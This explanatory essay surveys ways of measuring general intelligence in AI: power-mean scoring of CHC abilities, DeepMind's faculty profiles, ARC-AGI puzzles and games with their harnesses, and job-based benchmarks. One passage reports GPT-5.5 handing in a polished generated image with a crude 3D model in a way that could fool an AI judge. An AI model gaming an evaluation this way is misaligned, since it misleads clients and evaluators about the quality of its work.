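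### Why GPT-5 scores 57%, 24% or zero

The total is an arithmetic mean, so strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. A system with full marks in five abilities and zero in the other five gets 50%, the same as a system with half marks in all ten. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) argues that only the second system has anything like general intelligence.

The geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, is stricter. GPT-5 scores zero for memory storage, so its geometric mean is 0%. GPT-4 and a pocket calculator also get 0%, so the geometric mean is a poor way to track progress.

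Fourati's coherence-based measure is a compromise, and uses a family of averages called power means. For a chosen number p, one raises each score to the power p, takes the ordinary average of the results, and then raises that average to the power 1/p:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p).

When p is 1, this is the arithmetic mean. As p gets close to 0, it approaches the geometric mean, and when p is −1, it is the harmonic mean. A lower p penalizes uneven scores more. For example, if a system has only two abilities and scores 0.9 and 0.1 on them, its arithmetic mean is 0.5, its geometric mean is 0.3 and its harmonic mean is 0.18. A system that scores 0.5 on both has a mean of 0.5 in all three cases.

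Fourati's measure is the average of M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1. Since zero can't be raised to a negative power, Fourati replaces any zero with one millionth.

| | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0 | p = −0.5 | p = −1 | Average over all p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 24% |

(Fourati used scores for GPT-5 that add up to 58%. The published scores add up to 57% and give 23%.) The 16% in the middle column is GPT-5's geometric mean, which would be zero without the substitution of one millionth for scores of zero.

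The measure is very sensitive near zero. If GPT-5's score for memory storage rose from 0% to 1%, its arithmetic mean would rise from 57.0% to 57.1%, its geometric mean from 0% to 39%, and its coherence-based score from 23% to 36%. Raising memory storage to 30%, as Fourati does for a hypothetical GPT-6, would bring the coherence-based score to 54%. Fourati considers it a merit that repairing the worst weakness raises the score so much. But no examiner can reliably tell 0% from 1%, so a third of the final score could depend on a measurement error.

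The stricter averages also depend on how the list divides up mental abilities. Earlier versions of CHC treated storing and retrieving long-term memories as one ability. Merging GPT-5's 0% for storage and 40% for retrieval into a single 20% would leave nine abilities and raise the geometric mean from 0% to 54% of the human standard.

Fourati offers some outside support for the measure. GPT-5's 24% is close to the 18% that its best version scored on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-2, and GPT-4's 7% is close to the 6% it scored on another hard reasoning test. This support is weak because the percentages measure different things and could easily agree by coincidence. Models have since passed the human baseline on ARC-AGI-2, but that isn't evidence that they can now store memories.

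Fourati thinks a complete failure in one ability rules out general intelligence. In 1953, Henry Molaison had brain surgery for epilepsy and lost almost all his ability to form new memories of facts and events. His IQ remained above average, so it would be absurd to score his intelligence at zero. But he had lost much of his ability to learn, which is the main way in which people are generally intelligent. Someone who can learn the rules of an unfamiliar game in the afternoon but has forgotten them the next morning can master a much smaller range of things than other people.

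GPT-5's score of zero is therefore a serious weakness, which is clear without a formula. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% overall and still be badly limited by amnesia. They recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total.

### DeepMind's ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues also divide the mind into ten faculties, but they draw on neuroscience and laboratory experiments as well as test scores. Eight of the faculties are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text and actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing what one knows) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

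The two lists differ in ways that would affect the result. Mathematics and literacy together make up a fifth of the AGI score, and GPT-5 has full marks in both, but neither is a faculty on DeepMind's list. Burnell and colleagues also leave out speed, where GPT-5 is weak, because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. They make social cognition a tenth of the profile, while the AGI score gives a separate 2% to understanding other people's beliefs. They also separate learning from memory, because a system may fail to take something in, or take it in and lose it later.

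The result is a profile that gives a percentile for each faculty, relative to a sample of educated adults, with no total score. This avoids the argument about averages, although the examiners still have to combine results from several tasks into a score for each faculty. Burnell and colleagues published profiles only for imaginary systems, because they don't think existing benchmarks are good enough to test real ones.

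They found the largest gaps in tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. In March 2026 Google DeepMind and the data-science site Kaggle opened a contest, announced by Burnell and colleagues, with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of these five faculties. Entrants had a month to design tests and try them on leading models, and the results were due on 1 June. Good entries would be only the first step towards a profile, because examiners also have to give the tests to a large sample of people.

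### The Levels of AGI grid

In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and other Google DeepMind researchers proposed Levels of AGI, a grid that separates how well a system performs from how general it is. To count as general, a system must do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

| Level | Performance needed | Narrow example in 2023 | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
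| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

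The grid is useful because it allows a system to be a low-level AGI. Someone can agree ChatGPT was general in 2023 without thinking it was good at much, and can disagree with Brockman about Astra's level without denying that Astra is general.

A general system reaches a level on the grid if it performs that well on most tasks. A system at the 95th percentile on 80 tasks out of 100 could therefore count as an Expert AGI even if it were very bad at the other 20. If those 20 tasks all tested memory, Burnell and colleagues' profile would show a significant cognitive weakness, and the geometric mean would be close to zero. The grid also compares each skill with people who have that skill, so its standard is a composite of many people.

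### A general factor in machines

Researchers have looked for a g factor in machines by treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) analysed the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks of knowledge, science, mathematics and programming. All the correlations between benchmarks were positive, and one component explained 90% of the variance, compared with the usual 40% to 60% in people.

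Larger studies find a weaker but still very strong factor. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed 591 models and found that it accounted for 65.6% of the variance, with an average correlation of 0.73 between tests, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks.

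Part of this is due to progress over time, since later models beat earlier ones at nearly everything. Similarly, height correlates with vocabulary among schoolchildren because older children are taller and know more words. To adjust for this, Krakauer compared each model's score with the score expected for its release date, and the general factor's share fell from 90% to 77%.

Using only a few tests also inflates the figure. If k tests all correlate with one another at r, the first component explains (1 + (k − 1)r)/k of the variance, so even five uncorrelated tests would give 20%. The average correlation in Krakauer's data after allowing for time was 0.71, which gives 77% with five tests and 72% with twenty. Neither correction brings the machines' figure down to the human range.

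Krakauer thinks the general factor is now breaking up as companies build models that specialise in reasoning and rely on tools. Among models released from September 2024, it explained only 64% of the variance on four benchmarks. But there were only four such models, which Krakauer accepts is too few to confirm a second factor. When Krakauer analysed the newer and older models together, the general factor still explained about 90%.

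A strong general factor would help forecasters, because a model's score on one benchmark would predict its scores on others. It would be much weaker evidence of how general the models are because, as with people, a task that every test-taker fails doesn't affect the factor. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for memory storage, so a set of benchmarks could show a perfect general factor even if no model could store memories. The benchmarks in these studies are also mostly written problems, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* concludes that many of them measure the same thing.

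Ilić and Gignac call what the models share "achievement" rather than intelligence, because it looks more like acquired knowledge than an ability to solve new problems. Correlations between benchmarks describe a group of models, so they can't show what any one model can do. Krakauer therefore goes further than the evidence allows in suggesting that a claim to be approaching AGI should be a claim about these correlations. A strong factor also doesn't mean that the models are alike. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) tested 18 current models on several aspects of teamwork and found that models with similar total scores could score very differently on individual aspects.

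### Whether human tests work on machines

A test that measures one ability in people may measure something else in a machine. Most adults can repeat about seven digits after hearing them once. This limit reflects how much they can hold in mind, and people with longer digit spans tend to be better at reasoning. A language model can copy hundreds of digits because the whole list stays in its input, so its score is little evidence of how it reasons. Vocabulary tests have a similar problem. A person with a large vocabulary is usually good at picking up words from limited reading, but a model may have been trained on a large part of the internet.

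Hendrycks and colleagues accept part of this objection. In people, scores on reasoning puzzles predict performance on many other mental tests. The researchers don't assume that this holds for AI, so they give reasoning the same weight as every other ability they score.

Equal weights are still a choice, because each ability's weight depends on how many abilities are on the list. If storing and retrieving memories counted as one ability, GPT-5's total would be 61%, and if speed were left out, it would be 60%. These changes are small, so the objection that the weights are arbitrary doesn't change the conclusion that GPT-5 fell well short of the standard. The objection would matter much more for a system that scored 90%.

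*The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2025) rejects the use of CHC tests on language models. It argues that any general factor in machines comes from their training data, their design and quirks of how they process text, and so has nothing in common with the human one. It presents this as a theorem, but it only lists possible causes and doesn't prove that there are no others. Its evidence includes a 50-question test of knowledge on which eight models all got full marks. The paper calculates that the probability of this happening by chance is about 10^−120, which shows that the models weren't guessing. A test on which everyone gets full marks is too easy to compare the test-takers, whether they are models or people.

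Reynolds (2026) makes a more careful version of the objection in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*. A high score on legal questions might show general legal reasoning, or only an ability to answer questions when the relevant text is supplied. Both explanations fit the results equally well, and more questions of the same kind won't show which is right. The difference becomes clear when a lawyer asks the system to find current cases and write a memo. In a real example Reynolds gives, companies advertised legal research tools as free of made-up answers because of how they were built, but a later evaluation found made-up answers to more than 17% of queries.

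This suggests checking whether a human test predicts how well machines do on other tasks. Examiners could give Raven's matrices to fifty models and then set them other unfamiliar problems, such as finding the rule behind an invented code. If the models that did best on the matrices also did best on the new problems, even among models of the same age and size, the matrices would be measuring something like reasoning. If not, a model's percentile on the matrices would show little more than how good it is at matrices.

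### Whether notes count as memory

GPT-5's worst result, a zero for memory storage, depends on a rule against saving notes to a file and reading them in the next session. With such notes, it could repeat a limerick perfectly after 48 hours. Full marks for memory storage would raise its total from 57% to 67%, and its geometric mean would no longer be zero.

Hendrycks and colleagues don't want to give credit for workarounds for missing abilities, which they call "capability contortions". Developers often make up for the lack of long-term memory by putting huge amounts of text into the model's input, which is expensive and doesn't work well for tasks that last for weeks. Searching a database can supply facts, but they don't think it replaces learning from experience. They would prefer a module that keeps adjusting the model's internal numbers as the model works.

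Burnell and colleagues would test a system together with its tools, including any built-in notebook. They acknowledge that a system that can look up historical events on the internet is no longer showing how much history it remembers, so they would give people the same tools. But almost anyone can repeat a limerick with a notebook, so the test would no longer measure memory in either people or machines.

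The two approaches suit different purposes. An employer who wants to know whether a system will remember a client's preferences next week doesn't need to care where it stores them. Someone who wants to know whether the system can learn should use tasks where notes are a poor substitute for learning. Hendrycks and colleagues' list includes a few, such as recognising a person's voice two days after hearing it. An examiner could also let the system play an unfamiliar game for several days and see whether it improves. A file containing the rules would be some help, but it wouldn't make the system a skilled player, just as a good chess book doesn't by itself make a beginner skilled at chess.

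## Testing how quickly a machine learns something new

A system that gets better at an unfamiliar game can learn, but its improvement alone doesn't show whether it needed ten rounds of play or ten million. In 2019, François Chollet proposed defining intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how much new skill a system gains, over a range of tasks, from a given amount of prior knowledge and experience.

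### Why training counts against a score

Prior knowledge matters as well as speed. By this definition, someone who learns draughts in 50 games gets less credit if she was already a chess master and had most of the skill before she started.

Chollet discounts skill that comes from training data because developers can raise it as much as they like by adding more data. A Go program's superhuman skill is better evidence of how much it practised than of how well it would handle a different game. Block's conversation machine is the extreme case, since its programmers supply every reply in advance, so it never has to learn anything.

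The definition is hard to apply, because nobody knows how to put a person's experience and a model's on the same scale. A language model has read far more than anyone could in a lifetime, but a person starts with a brain that evolution spent hundreds of millions of years shaping. Chollet gets round this by setting tasks in which extra knowledge should be useless. His puzzles assume only "core knowledge", such as the idea of an object, simple geometry and counting, which children typically have before they are four (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026, *ARC Prize 2025*). If everyone starts with the same useful knowledge, any difference in results should come from how well they learn, provided the task really is new to the machine.

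### Two sets of coloured grids

Chollet's first benchmark, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles on grids of up to 30 by 30 squares in ten colours. The test-taker sees a few pairs of grids, typically three, in which a rule turns the first grid into the second. The rule is different in every puzzle. In one, it might be to fill every enclosed shape with yellow. The test-taker then gets two attempts to apply the rule to a new grid.

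People found most of these puzzles easy, but language models made almost no progress for years. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. Then OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before answering, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had trained o3 on the benchmark's public puzzles. Still, making models larger and training them on more text had barely raised scores before, so the jump was good evidence that reasoning during the test added something new.

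ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with harder puzzles in the same format. They take people about five minutes each instead of 30 seconds. The winner of that year's contest for open-source systems scored 24%, and the 2026 winner scored 91.25% (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026).

By then ARC Prize had doubts about what these scores meant. Its testers gave Gemini 3 Deep Think puzzles as arrays of digits, without naming the benchmark or saying that the digits stood for colours. In its reasoning, the model still matched 3 to green and 6 to magenta, as the benchmark does. *ARC-AGI-3* takes this as strong evidence that the model's training data included plenty of ARC material. The model had not necessarily seen the private puzzles, but it was already familiar with their format.

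A developer can prepare a model much more thoroughly without seeing any private puzzles. The model invents puzzles of the same type, solves them and checks the answers, and the developer then trains it on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, most new puzzles will be similar to one the model has practised. ARC Prize believes something like this happened with both benchmarks, intentionally or not.

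CompressARC, by contrast, had almost no prior training that could explain its results. It is a network with only 76,000 adjustable numbers that starts each puzzle from random values and learns from that puzzle alone. Chollet and colleagues report that it solved 20% of a set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. It learns very efficiently, but it is still a narrow system because it can do nothing else.

### A game with no instructions

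ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with games. The player sees a screen of 64 by 64 coloured squares and can press up to five keys, press an undo button or click on any square. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help.

In the public game ls20, the player has to find out that it is carrying a symbol around a maze, that touching a certain marker rotates the symbol, and that the symbol must match a target before the level ends. Moving uses up energy, and each refuelling station works only once. Pressing keys at random wins the first level about once in 355 tries. The first level of every game is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine the rules a player should have learned by then.

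The designers avoided letters, numbers and familiar pictures such as flowers. They considered two games too similar if one program could play both and was less than half as long as two separate programs put together. Of the 135 games, 110 are private, and these use mostly different rules from the public ones.

### How the scoring works

ARC Prize scores a machine on each level by dividing the human baseline by the number of actions the machine took, then squaring the result. The baseline is the number of actions taken by the median player who finished the level. A machine that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Only moves in the game count as actions, so the time a machine spends thinking doesn't affect its score.

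Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels (real games have at least six), the weights would be 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, for a total of 15. Suppose a machine matches the baseline on the first two levels but takes twice as many actions as the baseline on the other three.

| Level | Baseline ÷ machine's actions | Squared | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
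| 3 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 5 | 1.25 |
| Total | | | 15 | 6 |

The score is 6/15, or 40%, although the machine finished the whole game. A machine that matched the baseline on the first three levels and then got stuck would also score 40%, because 1 + 2 + 3 is 6. The two machines have quite different weaknesses, so the score alone isn't enough to identify a machine's weakness.

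A machine can earn a little extra credit on a level by beating the baseline, but *ARC-AGI-3* gives two different limits. Its formula caps the ratio at 1.15 and then squares it, which would allow a level score of 132%. Its text and ARC Prize's official documentation both give the maximum as 115%, so the lower figure is almost certainly right. The difference matters because extra credit on one level can make up for slow play on another, though a game's total can't exceed 100%. With the lower limit, a machine that earns the maximum on the first four levels can take about 20% more actions than the baseline on the fifth and still get full marks. With the higher limit, it could take 68% more.

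To save money, ARC Prize also stops a machine that uses five times the baseline on any level. This could badly understate what a slow starter can learn, because players must finish each level to reach the next. *ARC-AGI-3* calls the effect on scores negligible, since such a slow level would earn under 4% anyway, but the machine also loses the chance to score on later levels. Suppose a machine matches the baseline on level 1, needs six times the baseline on level 2, and then understands the game and matches the baseline on every remaining level. It would score 87% without the rule and 7% with it. People had a time limit but no such limit on actions.

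### From under 1% to 100%

When the games came out in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest among the leading models, at 0.50%. ARC Prize made the scoring slightly more generous in April, but a month or so of new models made little difference. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 only 0.18%, but scores then rose very quickly.

| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
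|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's *Results* lists one score for each model without naming the harness. For the last four models, that score is the higher figure. The lower figures for the last three come from Faisal. The skill has not spread to every model. On the same list, Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but 2.55% on the games.

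In a run that scored 98.6%, GPT-6 Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that the leading models tend either to misunderstand a game or to understand it and then play about as efficiently as people do. Before the launch, it had expected that machines would still need more actions than people even once they could finish the games.

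The score measures efficiency only within the game, while Chollet's definition also takes account of everything a system learned beforehand. Astra's low number of actions shows that it learned a new game from little experience of that game, which is impressive, but not that it has used its total experience better than a person has. Joscha Bach could therefore accept the result and still object that the model had to read the internet first.

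Astra's learning was also expensive. The best run in the standard harness cost $26,098 for 55 games, or about $475 a game, and the 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 a game. ARC Prize's human players received roughly $13 for each game they tried, before bonuses, mostly for their time. ARC Prize estimates that the energy their brains used would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game at electricity prices.

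### What each harness measures

The standard harness deletes a model's private reasoning after every move and keeps only the written reply, so the reply must include anything the model will need later. The Provider Adapter uses features that a company offers to all its customers. For Astra, it keeps the private reasoning from one move to the next and compresses the older parts of a long record instead of dropping them.

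These features mattered more than how much Astra reasoned. With reasoning switched off, it scored 96.7% in the adapter, compared with 62.7% in the standard harness at maximum effort. Its score there fell from 35.2% with no reasoning to 17.5% with a little, then rose to 38.6% with a medium amount. A plausible explanation is that a model with no private reasoning has to reason in its written reply, which the harness keeps, while a model that reasons a little in private loses most of that reasoning.

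GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% comes from the standard harness, so the comparable figure is 62.7%, not 99.9%. That is still an eightfold rise in about two months. Many readers saw the 7.8% beside the 99.9%, and TNW admits in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it had printed the two without a warning. It is also a mistake to say that Sol's 38.3% with OpenAI's settings beat Opus 5's 30.2%, because Sol was scored on the easier public games with its reasoning preserved, and Opus 5 on private games without these settings.

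Even two scores from the standard harness may not be fully comparable. According to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, the organisers rewrote the instructions at that point to invite models to keep notes. Retesting the six earlier models would have cost about $40,000, so they did not do it.

ARC Prize defends the standard harness by arguing that it treats every company's model alike and that a future AGI should be able to win under its conditions. But a person who forgot every unspoken thought after each key press would need excellent notes to get through ls20, and might well do badly at a game they could otherwise learn in ten minutes. The standard harness therefore tests note-taking along with learning. The adapter is fairer for comparing models with people, provided that nobody designed it for these games. The Decoder quotes Chollet making the same distinction,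 ruling out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark but accepting general settings that any customer can use.

Scores from harnesses built for the games can be very misleading. Researchers at Duke University developed a harness using three of the public games. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that it raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one other game but left it at 0% on another. The researchers had evidently supplied a strategy that worked in some games but not in others.

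### Seeing, understanding and planning

Researchers can't tell from a low score alone what went wrong, and they have disagreed about it. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviewed 160 recordings of the two models. Most often, a model noticed what a key did but never worked out how to use it. Opus 4.7 saw that one key turned a bucket and another tipped out paint, but didn't combine the two actions to paint the target picture. Sometimes a model mistook a game for one it knew, as when GPT-5.5 treated the game ls20 as the arcade game Breakout. Sometimes a model won a level by luck, kept its wrong theory of the game and failed the next level.

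The loss of private reasoning may have caused some of these apparent failures of understanding. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* suggests the same about the later GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.5 kept returning to the idea that one game was Tetris, Frogger or Pong, as a player would if they had forgotten why they rejected Tetris.

In *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, Banwait (2026) blames perception instead. People see a coloured picture, but a model may receive the same screen as 4,096 numbers. Banwait gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the first level of ls20 in different forms. With only the numbers, it made 200 to 300 moves and failed. With a picture, it needed 12 to 24 moves. When it also had a description of the shapes and could run code, it needed six, fewer than the human baseline of about ten.

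The contrast is striking, but it comes from one try at one level, and Banwait's own larger test suggests a smaller effect. His system, which uses a different model, scored 59.4% on the public games without its written briefing on the shapes and 63.5% with it. Perception may still be important, since other parts of the system also helped the model to see, but the test gives little support to the idea that perception determines everything. *ARC-AGI-3* draws the opposite conclusion from the Duke experiment, in which a model that had scored 0% on a game nearly mastered it from the same kind of input. That experiment isn't decisive either, because the Duke harness let the model write code, which can pick out shapes from numbers very well.

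The clearest evidence on planning comes from *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026). In their harness, the model writes its theory of the game as a program. The harness checks the program against everything that has happened so far, uses it to search for a winning sequence of moves, and plays those moves one at a time. If a move has an unexpected result, the harness stops and the model revises the theory. On the public games, Claude Fable 5 scored 99.2% this way, compared with 58.7% in an ordinary coding harness.

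Zeng and colleagues then removed one part at a time and had Opus 4.8 play the ten games with the longest human baselines. The full harness scored 72.9%. It scored 59.2% without the search for moves, 58.8% with a theory in prose instead of code, and 52.4% without the stop after a surprise. A model can understand the rules and still waste most of its moves. On one level of ls20, a model without the search already had a program that correctly predicted all 252 moves made so far, but it worked out its route itself and took 233 actions, compared with 65 for the full harness.

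Stronger models seem to need less of this help. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) compared four ways of organising a coding agent and found that switching to a better model often made more difference than switching methods. At its highest effort, GPT-5.6 Sol finished every public level with 41% fewer actions than the human baseline, using a method that only required it to keep a theory in words but also let it run code. The same model scored 7.8% on the private games in the standard harness. Some of that gap must come from the private games being harder, and Sol may have learned about the public games in training, since it was released after them. Still, the 7.8% score from July was probably a poor guide to what Sol could learn when it was able to write down a theory and run code.

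### Practice on similar games

Developers can also train a model on thousands of invented games like those in ARC-AGI-3, as they could with the grid puzzles. Keeping the test games private prevents the model from memorising the answers, but it can still practise on similar games.

Some people suspected that Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the format became public, had trained on similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that it scored 43.4 on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. That was about the same as two models that it had beaten easily on ARC-AGI-3 or that were no longer the newest. In a game with common rules, Opus 5 wrote out the hidden rules before making a move, but in one that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Ning thought these results were consistent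 with the model having trained on the genre.

Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that one bad game might be a fluke, since Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on a few ARC-AGI-3 games despite being far behind overall. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had improved on Witness overall, but by much less than on ARC-AGI-3. We would expect a smaller improvement elsewhere if Opus 5 had become somewhat better at learning and had also practised.

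Astra has done well on at least one quite different test. DiG-bench, released in August 2026, shows its games as short strings of letters, numbers and symbols, so practice with coloured grids should help little. In one game, the player tries out strings to discover a hidden rule and then sorts new strings by it, losing a life for each mistake. The designers reported that the best model they tested won 71.4% of the games. Zeng and colleagues found that Astra won 19 of the 21 public games at its highest effort with a basic harness, and all 21 with their own. Astra is unlikely to have practised the games much, since they came out only weeks before it did. This makes it harder to attribute the ARC-AGI-3 result to training for the test, though both benchmarks consist of small puzzles with fixed rules.

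However, a system can score well on ARC-AGI-3 because it was built specifically for the test's games. The 2026 contest invited such systems, and Faisal reports that the winner, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%. Nobody takes that as a sign that the winning system is nearly an AGI. Because specialisation can raise scores, ARC Prize keeps contest entries and specially made harnesses separate from its main results for general-purpose models.

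### If passing proves nothing

ARC Prize does not call Astra an AGI. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", TNW reports. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and the games test a small part of that ability. Each game has fixed rules and a definite end, and none is as messy or open-ended as ordinary life. ARC Prize had said at the launch that a top score would not prove AGI, so it did not change its position when a machine got one.

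In the spring, ARC Prize presented its leaderboard as a way for the public to sense how close models were to human-level general intelligence, and the models scored under 1%. If a score of 99.9% doesn't show that a machine has general intelligence, a sceptic may fairly ask how a score of 0.5% could have shown that a machine lacked it.

It is consistent to treat failure as more informative than success. Someone who can't read a simple sentence is not a scholar, but most people who can read one aren't scholars either. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a machine has a 20% chance of being generally intelligent, that a generally intelligent machine would pass the games 95% of the time, and that other machines would pass 30% of the time. A failure then lowers the chance from 20% to about 2%, while a pass raises it to 44%, which is still far from proof. Anyone who counted the low scores in March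 as evidence against general intelligence therefore has to count the high scores in September as some evidence for it.

The sceptic has a better case that the failures were unfair. The 95% assumes that a generally intelligent machine could show what it had learned. If a harness that deletes its thoughts would make such a machine fail half the time, then a failure lowers the chance of general intelligence only from 20% to about 15%. The scores of early 2026 were therefore weaker evidence than a figure below 1% suggested, but they were probably still evidence of a real weakness, because Astra later scored 62.7% under much the same restriction.

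*ARC-AGI-3* describes the gap between machines and people as "definitionally a moving target", to be measured with new tests as machines improve. New tests make some sense, since a gap that closes on one kind of task may remain on another. But if designers choose tasks that people can do and current models can't, machines will start with a low score for as long as designers can find such tasks. The low score shows that a gap exists, but not how large it is. How hard the designers had to search for those tasks would be better evidence of its size.

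ARC-AGI-4, which ARC Prize hopes to release in early 2027, is meant to test whether machines can come up with new ideas instead of applying known ones. That would be a harder test for people too. Many members of the public can do what a game like ls20 requires the first time they see it, but far fewer have ever had an important new idea. Unless the new tasks require only small, everyday inventions, a machine could fail them and still learn as quickly as most people.

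## Testing whether a machine can do people's work

Most people can do a job, even though most never have an important new idea. In a 2005 paper quoted in the Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis*, Nils Nilsson, a leading early AI researcher, suggested replacing the Turing test with an "employment test". Machines would pass if they could do the jobs people ordinarily do, and researchers could measure progress by the fraction of jobs that machines did acceptably. In a lecture, his examples of such jobs included convention planner, housekeeping cleaner, receptionist, financial examiner, computer programmer and roofer's helper.

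OpenAI's charter uses a similar criterion but requires systems to outperform people at most economically valuable work. A program that did the accounts as well as an ordinary bookkeeper would meet Nilsson's criterion but not OpenAI's.

Both versions depend on how one counts work. Suppose an economy has 100 lawyers who earn $200,000 each, 300 programmers who earn $120,000 and 1,000 cleaners who earn $30,000. A machine that can do law and programming but not cleaning can do most of the work if one counts occupations (two of three) or pay (65%), but not if one counts workers (29%).

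Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, think test tasks should not be chosen by their share of the economy. Their benchmark covers fields where they expect AI to matter most, such as chip design and quantitative trading, and deliberately leaves out government and real estate. That makes sense for a company deciding whether to pay for an expensive model. But a test of generality should include the fields where machines are less useful, because a narrow system would fail there.

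### Whole freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tests machines on projects that clients paid freelancers to do. It has 240 projects in 23 fields, worth more than $140,000 and over 6,000 hours of work (Epoch AI, *Remote Labor Index*). Most have visual results, such as animations, architectural drawings and product designs. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) says the freelancers reported spending an average of 29 hours on a project, and charged about $600. For one of the longest projects, a freelancer spent 60 hours making a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of their features.

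The machine gets the client's brief and files and must hand in finished work. Human evaluators compare this work with what the freelancer delivered, trying to judge as a reasonable client would. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the machine's work to be at least as good as the freelancer's.

The best system scored 2.5%, or six of 240 projects, when the benchmark came out. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports scores of 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8%, or 38 projects, for Claude Fable 5. (The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives Fable 5's score as 16.1%.) Anthropic has released two newer versions of Fable since then, so the current figure is probably higher.

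Some of this rise may come from better harnesses. In the first round, the machines had an hour per project and little suitable software. Fable 5 had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, and a second AI agent that criticised its drafts as a demanding client would. But Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% even after the organisers had lengthened the time limit and added software, so those two changes can't explain most of the rise.

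Human judges are expensive, and the Center for AI Safety tried replacing them with an AI judge. The AI judge gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, while human evaluators had given it 6.3%. One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how a machine could fool such a judge. The client wanted a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and realistic pictures of it. GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge has to open the 3D model in the right program and look around to notice this, and current AI systems are still weak at using such software.

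### Professional tasks against experts

OpenAI's benchmark GDPval covers more occupations, with shorter tasks. Its designers picked 44 occupations in which people do much of their work on computers, from the nine industries that contribute most to American GDP. Experts wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, 1,320 in all, and a typical task takes a professional about seven hours. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment company prepares a quote for a client, using a price list and international standards. In another, a supervisor at a firm of private investigators writes up an insurance claim from two field reports.

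Experts then compare the machine's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which, and choose the better one or call it a tie. Brand and Burnham report that in February 2026 the top model, GPT-5.2 Pro, won 60% of comparisons and tied 14%.

The human level on this scale is well below 100%. If the judges call 14% of comparisons a tie, a second, equally good professional would win 43% and lose 43%, and so would score 57%, counting wins and ties. The judges therefore already rated GPT-5.2 Pro above the average expert who supplied the reference work. Human level on the Remote Labor Index is also below 100%, because a second freelancer wouldn't match the first on every project. Fable 5's 15.8% is therefore closer to human level than it looks, though still far below it.

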